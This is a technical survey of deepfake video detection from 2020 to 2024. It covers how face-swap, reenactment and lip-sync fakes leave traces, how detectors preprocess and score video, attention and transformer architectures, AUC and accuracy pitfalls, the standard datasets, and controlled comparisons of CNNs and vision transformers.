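# Deepfake video detection, 2020 to 2024: transformers, attention, and audio-visual and temporal cues

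## Face-manipulated video and how detectors are built and scored

Deepfake detection uses software to decide whether a video of a person's face has been manipulated. A deepfake is a real video in which a program has altered the face, its expression or its lip movements, with or without a synthetic voice on the soundtrack. Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019), in *FaceForensics++*, note that the word also names one particular face-swapping method that spread through online forums. By 2020, deepfake tools ran on a consumer graphics card. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, argued that forensic experts can examine a single important video by hand but cannot review the hundreds of thousands that people upload every day. Nguyen-Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Passive Deepfake Detection*, cite a February 2024 fraud that cost the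 Arup Group $25.6 million, in which an attacker joined a video conference using an AI-generated likeness of an executive.

A detector is a model that takes a video or a single frame and returns a score that rises with the likelihood of a fake. Around 2020, most detectors were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up an image representation from small local filters. Over the next four years, researchers added attention layers and transformers, compared frames over time, and checked the picture against the sound. All of these methods rely on traces left by the generator, the software that makes the fake.

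### What generators alter and what traces remain

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head. *Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) calls the person in the original footage the target and the person whose face is added the donor, and describes the basic method behind many of the fakes then in circulation. Software finds the target's face in each frame, locates landmarks on it, and uses them to bring the face into a standard position. An autoencoder then generates the new face. Its encoder compresses a face image into a vector of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds an image from that vector. Everyone in the training material shares one encoder, but each person has a separate decoder, and training minimises the difference between each face and its reconstruction. Because the encoder is shared, its vector comes to hold things that vary in any face, such as expression, while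 each decoder learns the features of one individual. To make the fake, the software sends the target's face through the encoder and then through the donor's decoder, which produces the donor's face with the target's expression. The software then warps this face back into place, trims it with a mask and smooths the edge.

Each of these steps can go slightly wrong. The basic method synthesises faces of only 64 × 64 or 128 × 128 pixels, which the program then stretches to fit a sharper frame. The donor's skin may differ in colour from the target's neck and forehead. A badly shaped mask leaves a visible seam or lets part of the original face show through, and Dolhansky and colleagues mention the "double eyebrows" that appear when the mask stops at the eyebrow line. All of these are spatial traces, visible in a single frame. Other traces are invisible to the eye. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024)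 explain in *Deep Learning Technology for Face Forgery Detection* that blending a synthetic face into a real background disturbs the fine, high-frequency detail of the image. Some detectors convert the image into frequencies to find this disturbance.

Traces over time arise because most of these programs process each frame separately. Small errors in the landmark positions vary from frame to frame, so the pasted face flickers or jitters against the head. Dolhansky and colleagues included an extreme case in their data, a method that finds the best-matching donor image for each frame and morphs it into place. Its individual frames can fool a frame-by-frame detector, but the fake is obvious when the video plays. Another of their methods produced eyes that wandered in different directions.

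But generators improve, and dataset builders have deliberately removed many of these traces. Li and colleagues raised the synthetic face to 256 × 256 pixels, corrected its colour, and smoothed the landmark positions over time to reduce flicker. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeeperForensics-1.0*, went further by training their generator to keep the motion between neighbouring frames the same as in the original footage. A detector that relies on the basic method's flicker has less evidence to use in such videos.

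Face reenactment changes a person's expression but keeps their identity. Face2Face fits a 3D model to the faces in two videos and transfers one person's expression to the other, frame by frame. NeuralTextures, as Rössler and colleagues used it, changes only the mouth region. People find reenactments harder to spot than face swaps. Rössler and colleagues showed still images, half of them real, to 204 participants, mostly computer science students. They were right 68.7% of the time on uncompressed images and 58.7% on heavily compressed ones, where guessing would give 50%. On NeuralTextures images they did worse than guessing, except at the lowest quality.

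Lip-sync software is a form of reenactment that redraws the mouth in a video to match a speech track. Voice cloning can supply that track. Khalid, Tariq and colleagues (2021) combined the two in *FakeAVCeleb*. They transcribed the speech in a real video, then gave the text and a few seconds of the speaker's voice to a cloning program, SV2TTS, which generated the same words in an imitation of that voice. The cloned speech does not match the lips in the original video because SV2TTS cannot reproduce the exact timing of the original speech. A detector can find this mismatch only by comparing the sound with the picture. The researchers easily removed it by using a lip-sync program, Wav2Lip, to match the mouth to the cloned speech. A detector would then have to rely on smaller timing errors or on signs of synthesis in either the audio or the video.

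Face swaps, reenactment and lip-sync change a small area and leave the rest of the recording as the camera made it, as Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) stress in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*. Fully synthetic video has no border between real and altered pixels, and no original footage from which the face could deviate. A detector built to find blending borders has none to find in such video, so its scores on manipulated faces are weak evidence of how well it would detect fully synthetic clips.

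### From video file to score

Most detectors prepare videos the same way, and Yermakov and colleagues describe a widely used version from DeepfakeBench, a common test bed for detectors. The program samples 32 evenly spaced frames from the video. In each frame, it finds the largest face, aligns it by its landmarks and draws a box around it. It enlarges the box by a factor of 1.3, crops the image to the box, resizes the crop to 224 × 224 pixels and saves it without further compression. The network then scores each crop, and the video's score is the average of the 32 scores.

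Cropping video frames to the face can make a detector much more accurate. Rössler and colleagues trained the same CNN, XceptionNet, once on whole frames and once on enlarged face crops. On lightly compressed video, it correctly classified 74.78% of whole frames and 95.73% of crops. Resizing a whole frame to the network's small input size presumably removes much of the fine detail that separates a synthetic face from a real one. But cropping relies on a face finder, which can fail. In tests by Yermakov and colleagues, the face finder failed on 185 of 2,500 real videos and 111 of 2,500 fakes from one dataset, and those videos were left out of the results. Rössler and colleagues instead counted frames without a detectable face as fake in their public benchmark. Such choices affect published scores independently of the network.

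Averaging frame scores can hide a short manipulation. Suppose a forger alters an eighth of a video, so that 4 of the 32 sampled frames score 0.9 and the other 28 score 0.1. The average is 0.2, and the detector classifies the video as real. Sampling frames at even intervals also misses fast changes. In a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second, the sampled frames are about a third of a second apart, so flicker between neighbouring frames is lost. This doesn't affect a frame-level detector, which scores each frame separately. A video-level detector takes a sequence of frames and can use the changes between them, but it needs closely spaced frames to detect flicker.

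Liu, Tao and Zhou (2024), in *From Single-modal to Multi-modal Facial Deepfake Detection*, describe training as a search for the network parameters that give the smallest average error over a collection of videos labelled real or fake. For video with sound, the network receives both streams, and the picture and voice may be labelled separately. Few detectors are trained from scratch. XceptionNet, for instance, had already learned to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This first stage is called pretraining. Rössler and colleagues then adapted the network to detect fakes, a step called fine-tuning. They replaced its last layer with a real-or-fake output, trained that layer alone for three passes through the data, and then trained the whole network for fifteen more.

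### Self-attention

A vision transformer (ViT) replaces the local filters of a CNN with an operation called self-attention. It first cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, known as a token. With patches of 14 × 14 pixels, a 224 × 224 crop gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. The self-attention layer multiplies every token by three matrices that it learns in training and so obtains three new vectors for it: a query, a key and a value. If the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a key, the output is

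**Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V**

The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The sum is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d keeps the sums from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. The softmax then raises *e* to the power of each scaled sum and divides by the row's total, which gives each token a set of positive weights that add up to 1. The token's new version is the weighted average of all the values.

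In a small example, three tokens have two numbers each: left cheek (1, 0), right cheek (1, 0) and mouth (0, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, the three matrices leave the tokens unchanged, so each token's query, key and value all equal the token itself. The dot product of the mouth's query is 0 with each cheek's key and 1 with its own. Dividing by √2 gives 0, 0 and 0.71, and the exponentials of these are 1, 1 and 2.03. Dividing the exponentials by their sum, 4.03, gives the weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The new mouth token is 0.25 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (1, 0) + 0.50 × (0, 1) = (0.50, 0.50). The same calculation for the left cheek gives weights of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and a new token of (0.80, 0.20).

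After one layer, the mouth token carries information about the cheeks, however far apart the patches lie. A CNN has to pass such information through many layers of small filters. Comparing distant patches directly helps detect fakes because two regions, such as a mouth and a chin from different images, often look natural separately but do not match. Tokens can also stand for successive frames, so that attention compares moments in time. In cross-attention, the queries come from one input, such as the video, and the keys and values come from another, such as the audio. Because the attention formula does not account for order, designers add a position code to each token.

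The drawback, which Ma and colleagues also mention, is the amount of computation, because attention compares every token with every other. One crop of 256 tokens requires 65,536 comparisons per layer. Attention across all the patches of 32 frames involves 8,192 tokens and about 67 million comparisons, so detectors that analyze video across frames need a way to reduce this number.

### AUC, accuracy and rare fakes

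The usual measure of a detector is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of fakes a detector catches against the share of real videos it wrongly flags, as the threshold between "real" and "fake" varies. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real video. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0, which many papers write as 50% and 100%.

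Suppose three real videos score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 and three fakes score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The fake has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one real video and one fake, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The exception is the real video at 0.6 paired with the fake at 0.5. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as fake, the detector gets five of the six videos right, an accuracy of 83%.

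If 0.5 is added to every score, treated as a raw output that may exceed 1, the real videos score 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 and the fakes 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The order has not changed, so the AUC is still 8/9. But every video is now above the threshold, so the detector labels all six as fake and accuracy falls to 50%. Something similar can happen when a detector is used on video of a different quality from its training data. Rössler and colleagues trained a version of XceptionNet on heavily compressed video and tested it on images that they had randomly resized and recompressed. It recognised 96.36% of the images made with the DeepFakes method, but labelled nearly half of the real images as fake. A high AUC on new material therefore indicates a good ranking, but the user still has to find a threshold that works for that material.

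Accuracy is also misleading when one class dominates the test. Khalid and colleagues released 20,000 videos of which 500 are entirely real, so a program that always answers "fake" is right on 97.5% of them. Real videos dominate ordinary internet traffic, where Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake. They propose a weighted precision, TP / (TP + αFP), where TP is the number of fakes caught, FP is the number of real videos flagged, and α corrects for how much rarer fakes are in reality than in the test. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and flags 1% of real videos would raise 910 alarms on a test of 1,000 real and 1,000 fake videos, and 900 of them would be correct. With α = 100, the value Dolhansky and colleagues use for illustration, its weighted precision is 900 / 1,900, or 47%. At one fake per million videos, it would raise about 10,000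 false alarms for each fake. AUC does not reflect this imbalance because it compares one fake with one real video at a time, regardless of how many of each there are.

Published AUC figures are also calculated in two ways. A frame-level AUC treats every frame as an item, while a video-level AUC gives each video one score. Khalid and colleagues report frame-level AUC and Yermakov and colleagues report video-level AUC, so their figures are not directly comparable. Even when papers use the same measure, preparation and training settings differ between laboratories. Nguyen-Le and colleagues compared scores from original papers with scores that DeepfakeBench obtained under common settings. On DFDC, a standard dataset, Face X-ray, which detects blending borders, scored 80.92 in the original paper and 63.26 in DeepfakeBench.

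### The general datasets

Six collections supply most of the training and test videos in research on face manipulation between 2020 and 2024.

| Dataset | Year | Real videos | Fake videos | Content of the fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 2019 | 1,000 | 4,000 | Two face-swap and two reenactment methods |
| Celeb-DF v2 | 2019 | 590 | 5,639 | One improved face-swap method |
| DFDC | 2020 | 23,654 | 104,500 | Eight methods, mostly autoencoder face swaps |
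| DeeperForensics-1.0 | 2020 | 50,000 | 10,000 | One face-swap method, with added distortions |
| FakeAVCeleb | 2021 | 500 | 19,500 | Face swap, lip-sync and cloned voices |
| KoDF | 2021 | 62,166 | 175,776 | Six synthesis models, mostly Korean faces |

Nguyen-Le and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of papers on image and video detection train on FaceForensics++. The dataset contains 1,000 YouTube videos of people facing nearly forward, along with fakes made from them by four methods. Two of the methods swap faces: DeepFakes uses the autoencoder method described above, and FaceSwap uses a 3D face template and conventional computer graphics. The other two, Face2Face and NeuralTextures, alter expressions. Every video comes in raw, lightly compressed (c23 or HQ) and heavily compressed (c40 or LQ) versions. Compression erases traces of manipulation, and XceptionNet's accuracy fell from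 99.26% on raw video to 81.00% at c40. The fixed split assigns 720 source videos to training and 140 each to validation and testing.

Celeb-DF, from Li and colleagues, uses interviews with 59 celebrities. The first release had only 795 fakes, and later papers call the larger release v2. The official test set has 178 real and 340 fake videos, according to the survey *Deepfake Detection* (2022). Its successor, *Celeb-DF++* (2025), covers 22 methods of face swap, reenactment and talking-face generation, on the grounds that testing on a single method cannot show whether a detector generalises.

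The DeepFake Detection Challenge dataset (DFDC) was used in a 2020 public competition with 2,114 teams. Dolhansky and colleagues filmed paid, consenting actors indoors and outdoors without professional lighting, and 960 of them appear in the ten-second clips. Half of the hidden test set came from the internet. Some papers report results on an earlier preview release of about 5,000 videos. Some videos in the dataset have replaced voices, and accounts of how these were labeled conflict. Khalid and colleagues write that a replaced voice makes the whole video count as fake, while Dolhansky and colleagues write that voice changes did not count as deepfakes in the competition. Under either practice, the labels don't identify whether the audio or the video was altered.

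DeeperForensics-1.0 contains 10,000 fake videos, but only 1,000 are distinct. Jiang and colleagues made these by recording 100 actors in a studio and swapping their faces onto the 1,000 real videos of FaceForensics++. The other 9,000 are copies with blur, noise, compression and similar distortions. FakeAVCeleb is the only one of the six collections that labels sound and picture separately. It has 500 real videos, 500 with a real picture and a cloned voice, 9,000 with an altered picture and the real voice, and 10,000 in which both are fake. *KoDF* (2021) adds 403 participants, mostly Korean, whereas earlier datasets showed mainly people from other groups. Several of these collections have flaws that a detector can learn to rely on instead of signs of manipulation. Later datasets pose a different problem because they alter only a few words in a longer recording.

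### Three kinds of test

An in-dataset test uses new videos from the same collection as the training videos. The training and test videos have similar people, cameras, compression and generators, and scores near 100% are common. Yermakov and colleagues found the validation set of FaceForensics++ so similar to its training set that every version of their detector quickly reached its best validation score, and that score did not predict how the versions would differ on other datasets.

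In a cross-manipulation test, researchers leave one manipulation method out of training. For example, they might train a detector on DeepFakes, FaceSwap and Face2Face and test it on NeuralTextures, with all four applied to the same source videos. Since little besides the generator changes, a drop in the score is probably due to the generator. A cross-dataset test uses videos from a collection not used in training, so faces, cameras, compression and generator all change together. This is closer to practical use, but a drop is harder to explain.

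In an early test of how detectors handle unfamiliar videos, Jiang and colleagues trained five networks, four of which use several frames, on undistorted videos from DeeperForensics-1.0. Accuracy was 98.5% to 100% on test videos of the same kind, but 74.75% to 79.25% on a hidden set of 400 videos, which were made by several unknown methods and then distorted. Networks trained on a single FaceForensics++ method reached only 52% to 64% on the hidden set. That set was unusually hard because its fakes had to fool at least 50 of 100 human observers. Accuracy also depends on a decision threshold, so part of the drop may come from all scores shifting up or down.

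These tests sometimes overlap. DeeperForensics-1.0 borrows its target videos from FaceForensics++, so a detector trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on DeeperForensics-1.0 is tested on a new generator but familiar footage, which makes the test closer to cross-manipulation. Yermakov and colleagues trained on FaceForensics++ alone, but chose their settings using validation videos from several other collections, including Celeb-DF++, on which they later reported results. They kept the test videos out of the validation set, but such a test is still a little less blind than one on a collection that had no influence on the detector.

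## Attention and transformers applied to single frames

*Cross-Forgery Analysis of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Deepfake Image Detection* (2022) notes that most detectors for manipulated video score one frame at a time. The evidence in a frame may be small, such as an altered mouth or a seam a few pixels wide. A standard CNN averages its final features over the whole image before classifying, so unaltered skin and background dilute that evidence. Researchers first addressed this by adding attention maps to CNNs to give some parts of the image more weight than others. From 2021 they also used vision transformers, in which every patch of the face exchanges information with every other patch. Published experiments rarely test whether this exchange itself improves detection.

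### Attention maps in CNNs

A CNN turns an image into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one area of the image. Dang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Detection of Digital Face Manipulation*, inserted a layer that calculates a weight for each cell. If F is the grid of features and M is the map that the layer produces, the new features are

**F′ = F ⊙ sigmoid(M)**

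The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies every feature in a cell by that cell's weight. A cell with a weight of 0.1 loses most of its signal, so later layers work mainly with the areas the map marks as altered. Unlike self-attention, this layer does not compare cells with one another.

The researchers trained the map against a mask of the pixels that the forger had changed. To make the mask, they subtracted each fake from its original and marked every pixel that differed by more than a tenth of the full brightness range. Real faces had a mask of zeros and fully synthetic faces a mask of ones. Training minimised

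**L = L_classifier + λ‖M − M_mask‖₁**

The first term penalises wrong real-or-fake answers. The second adds up the absolute differences between the map and the mask, weighted by λ, which they set to 1. For fakes without an available original, they tried a weaker rule: the highest value in the map should be close to 0.75 for a fake, and every value should be close to 0 for a real face. They also trained a version with no rule for the map.

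Dang's team added the attention layer to XceptionNet and trained it on part of their own collection of 299,039 images, which included face swaps, reenactments, edited features such as hair or age, and fully synthetic faces. The mask-trained layer raised the AUC only from 99.61 to 99.64, since there was almost no room for improvement. They therefore relied on a stricter measure, the share of fakes caught when the detector may wrongly flag only 0.01% of real images, which rose from 77.42% to 83.83%. But their test set has about 25,500 real images, so 0.01% is two or three images, and a few unusual faces determine the result. The figure also ranged from 28.51% to 83.83% depending on where in the network they placed the layer. The gain is clearer in VGG16, a shallower CNN, whose AUC rose from 96.95 to 99.46.

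An attention map can help a classifier without showing where the forgery is. In the ablation, the version with no constraint on its attention map had the highest AUC, 99.76, but its map agreed with the true mask on only 12.89% of pixels. Training with masks raised agreement to 88.44%. Heat maps that appear to explain a detector's decision should also be checked against known masks.

On unfamiliar videos, the layer helped less than better training data did. Dang and colleagues trained networks on UADFV, a set of only 49 real and 49 fake videos, and on their own large, varied collection, then tested them on Celeb-DF. The layer raised the AUC from 52.2 to 57.1 after training on UADFV, and from 63.9 to 64.4 after training on the larger collection. Without the layer, switching from UADFV to the larger collection raised the AUC by 11.7 points. The layer helped more when the network trained on the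 larger collection was tested on UADFV, where it raised the AUC from 75.6 to 84.2.

A single attention map may highlight one obvious flaw and miss others. *Multi-attentional Deepfake Detection* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to telling apart similar bird species, which may differ only in beak colour. The paper's network therefore uses four maps, each meant to cover a different part of the face. It begins with EfficientNet-B4, a seven-stage CNN, and a small module calculates the maps from the features of the fifth stage.

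The network combines these maps with fine texture, which tends to disappear in the deeper stages of a CNN. It averages the second-stage features over small areas and subtracts the averages from the features, which leaves only the rapid local variation. A few more convolutional layers strengthen this variation. The network then multiplies the result by each map, sums over all positions and scales the sum to a fixed length, so that a strong map does not outweigh a faint one. The classifier receives the resulting four texture vectors, one per map, together with a summary of the deepest features.

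When the researchers trained the network in the ordinary way, all four maps settled on the same region. They added a regional independence loss to keep them apart:

**L_RIL = Σ max(‖V_j − c_j‖² − m_in, 0) + Σ max(m_out − ‖c_j − c_k‖², 0)**

V_j is the feature vector that map j collects from one image, and c_j is a running average of that vector over the training images. The first term pulls V_j towards c_j when the squared distance between them exceeds a margin, m_in, so that each map covers the same part of every face. The margin is 0.05 for real faces and 0.1 for fakes, which vary more. The second term pushes the averages of different maps apart until their squared distance reaches m_out, which is 0.2. For example, two averages at a squared distance of 0.05 add a penalty of 0.15.

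The total loss also includes cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong classification. If the detector assigns probability p to "fake", the penalty is −log p for a fake and −log(1 − p) for a real image. A fake scored at 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11, and one scored at 0.1 gets 2.30. Even when the maps covered separate regions, they responded to the same kind of evidence, such as facial landmarks. During training, the researchers therefore blurred the area under one randomly chosen map, which forced the network to find evidence elsewhere.

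After training on FaceForensics++, the detector by Zhao and colleagues had a frame-level AUC of 67.44 on Celeb-DF, compared with 64.29 for EfficientNet-B4 alone. Using several attention maps explains little of that gain. The full detector uses four maps, and versions with one, two, three and five maps scored 67.30, 65.74, 66.86 and 66.82. Four maps without the special loss and the blurring scored 64.86, so these additions mainly repaired a problem that the extra maps had caused. The one-map version used neither addition, and its advantage over EfficientNet-B4 probably comes from the texture branch, the single map or the way the network pools features, which Zhao and colleagues did not test separately.

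### A vision transformer on a face crop

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and calculates attention weights between pairs of them. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 face crop contains 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which the network multiplies by a learned matrix to make a token. It then adds a class token, a learned vector that starts the same for every image and collects information from the patches as it passes through the layers. This makes 197 tokens. Every token has a weight for every token, including itself, so there are 197 × 197 = 38,809 attention weights.

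Each layer runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, so the heads can relate the patches in different ways. The common version ViT-B/16 has 12 layers of 12 heads, and these 144 heads calculate about 5.6 million attention weights for one face. After the last layer, a small classifier converts the class token into the probability that the face is fake. Training normally minimises cross-entropy, as it does for a CNN.

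This design is less suited to detecting fine traces. A blending seam may be only a few pixels wide and lie inside one patch, and the network multiplies all 768 of the patch's values by one matrix before it compares patches. A CNN starts with small overlapping filters that respond to such detail wherever it appears. Coccomini, Messina and colleagues (2021) argue in *Combining EfficientNet and Vision Transformers for Video Deepfake Detection* that this built-in preference for local structure helps a network find abnormal patches and learn from less data. Several early designs therefore placed a CNN in front of the transformer.

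### CNN-transformer hybrids

*Deepfake Video Detection Using Convolutional Vision Transformer* (Wodajo and Atnafu, 2021) introduced CViT, one of the first deepfake detectors to combine a convolutional network with a transformer. Its 17 convolutional layers reduce a 224 × 224 face crop to a 7 × 7 grid with 512 features per cell. A transformer with eight attention heads then classifies the grid as real or fake. The model is trained with cross-entropy loss.

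Wodajo and Atnafu's description leaves it unclear whether attention compared separate regions of the face. Their position embedding has two rows, and a ViT normally has one row per token. That would leave one row for the class token and one for the entire face. But they also mention seven patches, which does not fit two rows.

Wodajo and Atnafu trained CViT, which combines a CNN with a transformer, on DFDC and measured an AUC of 0.91 on 400 other DFDC videos. On FaceForensics++, which was not in the training data, accuracy was 93% on the Deepfakes method, 69% on FaceSwap, 60% on NeuralTextures and 46% on FaceShifter, a later face-swap method. They did not test the CNN without the transformer. On DFDC, accuracy was 83.4% with one face detector and 91.5% with another. When they left in the crops that contained no face, accuracy fell to 69.5%. Coccomini and colleagues later ran the released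 CViT model on 5,000 DFDC test videos and measured an AUC of 0.843.

Their own hybrids start with EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network in its family, pretrained on other images. In the simpler version, Efficient ViT, the CNN turns each 7 × 7 chunk of the face into a feature vector, which becomes a token for a transformer. Manipulation can also leave larger traces, so the second version, Convolutional Cross ViT, adds a branch that works with 54 × 54 chunks. Cross-attention lets each branch draw on the other's tokens. Each branch produces a raw score from its class token, and a sigmoid converts the sum of the two scores into a probability. The loss is again cross-entropy.

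On the 5,000 DFDC videos, Efficient ViT had an AUC of 0.919 and the two-branch version 0.947, which suggests that the second scale helped. A two-branch version with the CNN from CViT in place of EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.925, so the choice of CNN mattered nearly as much. The researchers then averaged the scores for each person separately and called the video fake if any person passed the threshold. This raised the AUC slightly, to 0.951, and helps with videos in which only one of several faces is fake.

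These tests still do not isolate the transformer's contribution, because the researchers did not report results for EfficientNet-B0 alone. An ensemble of six larger EfficientNets, without any transformer, scored 0.972 on the same videos, but it has 462 million parameters, compared with 101 million for the two-branch hybrid. The researchers also did not test across datasets, since they trained on DFDC and FaceForensics++ together and tested on both. Even with FaceForensics++ in the training data, mean accuracy on that dataset was only 80%, and accuracy on NeuralTextures was 69%.

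*GenConViT* (2023) adds reconstructed images to the CNN-transformer hybrid. It averages the predictions of two networks. Network A passes the face through an autoencoder to produce a new image, then processes both images with a pair of hybrids. In each hybrid, a CNN called ConvNeXt extracts features and passes them to Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. The network joins the hybrids' two outputs, 1,000 numbers each, and classifies the result.

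Network B has the same structure but uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes the face as a mean and a variance and rebuilds it from a random sample of that distribution. Its loss is cross-entropy plus the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, which rewards accurate reconstruction. Network A is trained with cross-entropy alone, so its autoencoder can output any image that helps the classifier, even one that doesn't reproduce the face.

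The developers trained the networks on about 827,000 face images from five collections. AUC on test videos from the same collections was 99.9 for DFDC, 99.6 for FaceForensics++ and 98.1 for Celeb-DF. Averaging the two networks' outputs helped mainly on Celeb-DF, where accuracy was 85.42% for network A, 83.97% for network B and 90.94% for the two combined. The developers tried other combinations of CNN and transformer, but *GenConViT* gives no scores for ConvNeXt or Swin alone.

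In another experiment, they left one collection out of training at a time and tested on it, using about 5% of the training images to save computation.

| Collection left out of training | Real images classified correctly | Fake images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF v2 | 99.78% | 11.56% |
| DFDC | 95.31% | 28.84% |
| FaceForensics++ | 86.78% | 44.20% |
| Trusted Media | 97.78% | 56.66% |
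| DeepfakeTIMIT | 95.98% | 91.36% |

GenConViT's overall accuracy on Celeb-DF was 55.67% when trained without that dataset and about 97% when trained with it. Changing the depth and width of the CNN did not close the gap. The detector classified nearly all the real faces correctly but missed most of the fakes, so part of the drop may come from scores that shifted below the decision threshold. DeepfakeTIMIT, which contains simpler manipulations, was the exception to this pattern. The non-profit TrueMedia.org later used GenConViT to check videos circulating online.

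### Frequency features beside pixels

Compression can make traces of forgery invisible in the pixels, although some remain detectable in the image's frequencies. It weakened the texture branch of Zhao and colleagues' detector, which had an AUC of 90.40 on heavily compressed FaceForensics++ video. F3-Net, which analyses frequencies, scored 93.30. *M2TR* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a transformer that uses both pixel and frequency information.

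M2TR passes the face through a few convolutional layers, which reduce its width and height to a quarter. Two streams then process the features. In the first, different attention heads use patches of different sizes. For a 224 × 224 image, the feature map would be 56 × 56, so a head with 7 × 7 patches would compare 64 tokens and a head with 28 × 28 patches would compare four. Small patches are suited to detecting a colour mismatch at the corner of the mouth, and large ones to detecting a boundary around the face.

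The second stream applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of waves, from slow changes to fast ones. It multiplies the strength of each wave by a number learned in training and then converts the result back:

**W = F⁻¹(G ⊙ F(M))**

Here M is the grid of features, F is the Fourier transform, G holds the learned numbers and W is the filtered grid. For example, the row 10, 12, 10, 12 is an average of 11 plus a fast wave that alternately subtracts and adds 1. If the filter multiplies the fast wave by 5 and leaves the average alone, the row becomes 6, 16, 6, 16, which makes the faint pattern strong. Each wave extends over the whole grid, so one learned number changes every position.

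A fusion block then builds queries, keys and values from the two streams, combines them by attention and adds the result to the pixel features. M2TR repeats the whole sequence four times. Besides the real-or-fake answer, it outputs a mask of the altered pixels, because Wang and colleagues expected a network trained only on two labels to overfit, or learn peculiarities of its training images. The loss is

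**L = L_class + L_mask + 0.001 × L_contrast**

The first two terms are the cross-entropy for the label and for each pixel of the mask. The third pulls the features of real faces towards their average and pushes those of fakes away from it. It treats the classes differently because real images resemble one another more than fakes from different generators do.

The team reports that M2TR outperformed earlier detectors by clear margins. One test dataset was their own SR-DF, which contains 4,000 fakes made with two newer face-swap methods and two newer reenactment methods. The team made the fakes from the real videos in FaceForensics++, so, as with DeeperForensics-1.0, the footage is familiar to a detector trained on FaceForensics++.

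Frequency analysis helps more with compression than with unfamiliar datasets, judging by the scores Zhao's team collected for F3-Net. Its AUC was 5.1 points higher than EfficientNet-B4's on heavily compressed FaceForensics++, but 0.9 points higher (65.17 against 64.29) on Celeb-DF after training on FaceForensics++.

### Consistency between parts of the face

A face swap usually replaces the eyes, nose and mouth but leaves the target's jaw, ears and hair, so the inner and outer face belong to different people. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Celebrities from DeepFake with Identity Consistency Transformer*, train a transformer to detect this mismatch. The network extracts identity information from the inner and outer regions of a face image. A consistency loss trains it to determine whether the two identities agree, and disagreement is evidence of a fake.

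The method does not depend on the traces of any particular generator, and Dong's team reports that it generalises better than other detectors across datasets and to degraded images. If the suspected target is a celebrity, the detector can also use information about that person's identity. Because the method compares the identities of the inner and outer face, it has little to detect in reenactments and lip-synced videos, where both still belong to one person.

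UIA-ViT, another transformer from 2022, compares patches without first identifying the person. *A Timely Survey on Vision Transformer for Deepfake Detection* (2024) describes its training in two parts, the first of which estimates which patches are forged, without a mask. This part models the features of genuine and forged patches as separate multivariate Gaussian distributions, each defined by an average and by how the features vary around it. It then provisionally labels each patch according to which distribution it fits better. With a single feature, for instance, genuine patches might average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and forged patches 4 with a standard deviation of 2. A patch with a value of 3 would count as forged, because it is three standard deviations from the genuine average but only half of one from the forged average.

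The network uses these provisional labels to learn which patches are consistent with one another. The second part combines the class token with patch features weighted by that consistency, and the network uses the result to decide whether the image is real or fake. This avoids the main drawback of the mask-based training that Dang and colleagues used, which requires the original of every fake. But the provisional labels can be wrong, and the network then trains on the errors. Comparing patches, unlike comparing identities, can in principle detect a mouth altered by NeuralTextures, because the mouth comes from a generator and the cheeks come from a camera.

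### A controlled comparison with CNNs

Many researchers think transformers detect deepfakes better because they relate distant parts of a face. *A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* (2022) reports that, in another comparison by Coccomini's team, vision transformers generalised better to images from new methods. The hybrid models don't settle whether the transformer is responsible, because their developers never tested them without it. *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (Hasan, Hera and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test. It compares ViT-B/16 with two CNNs, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, using the same face crops, data splits, image distortions and training settings. All three models were pretrained on ImageNet, and each video's score was the average of its frame scores.

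| Detector | Parameters | AUC on FaceForensics++ | Accuracy on FaceForensics++ | AUC on Celeb-DF v2 | Accuracy on Celeb-DF v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 0.913 | 80.2% | 0.763 | 60.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 0.955 | 82.0% | 0.949 | 88.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.8 million | 0.840 | 77.4% | 0.950 | 92.8% |

These are in-dataset results. Hasan's team concludes that the transformer outperforms both CNNs at the video level on both datasets, but the table supports this only in part. On Celeb-DF, the transformer has the highest accuracy, but its AUC only matches that of ResNet-18, which is about an eighth of its size. High accuracy is also easier to reach on Celeb-DF because about 85% of the test frames are fake. On FaceForensics++, the transformer has lower accuracy and AUC than both CNNs.

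Hasan and colleagues also describe the transformer's video-level scores as steadier. Over three training runs with different random starting points, its AUC stayed between 0.839 and 0.842 on FaceForensics++ and between 0.948 and 0.954 on Celeb-DF. In one run, averaging over each video's frames raised AUC from 0.814 to 0.842 on FaceForensics++ and from 0.928 to 0.954 on Celeb-DF. But they trained each CNN only once, and their tables do not give frame-level scores for the CNNs, so no published figures support the claim that CNN scores vary more from frame to frame and gain less from averaging.

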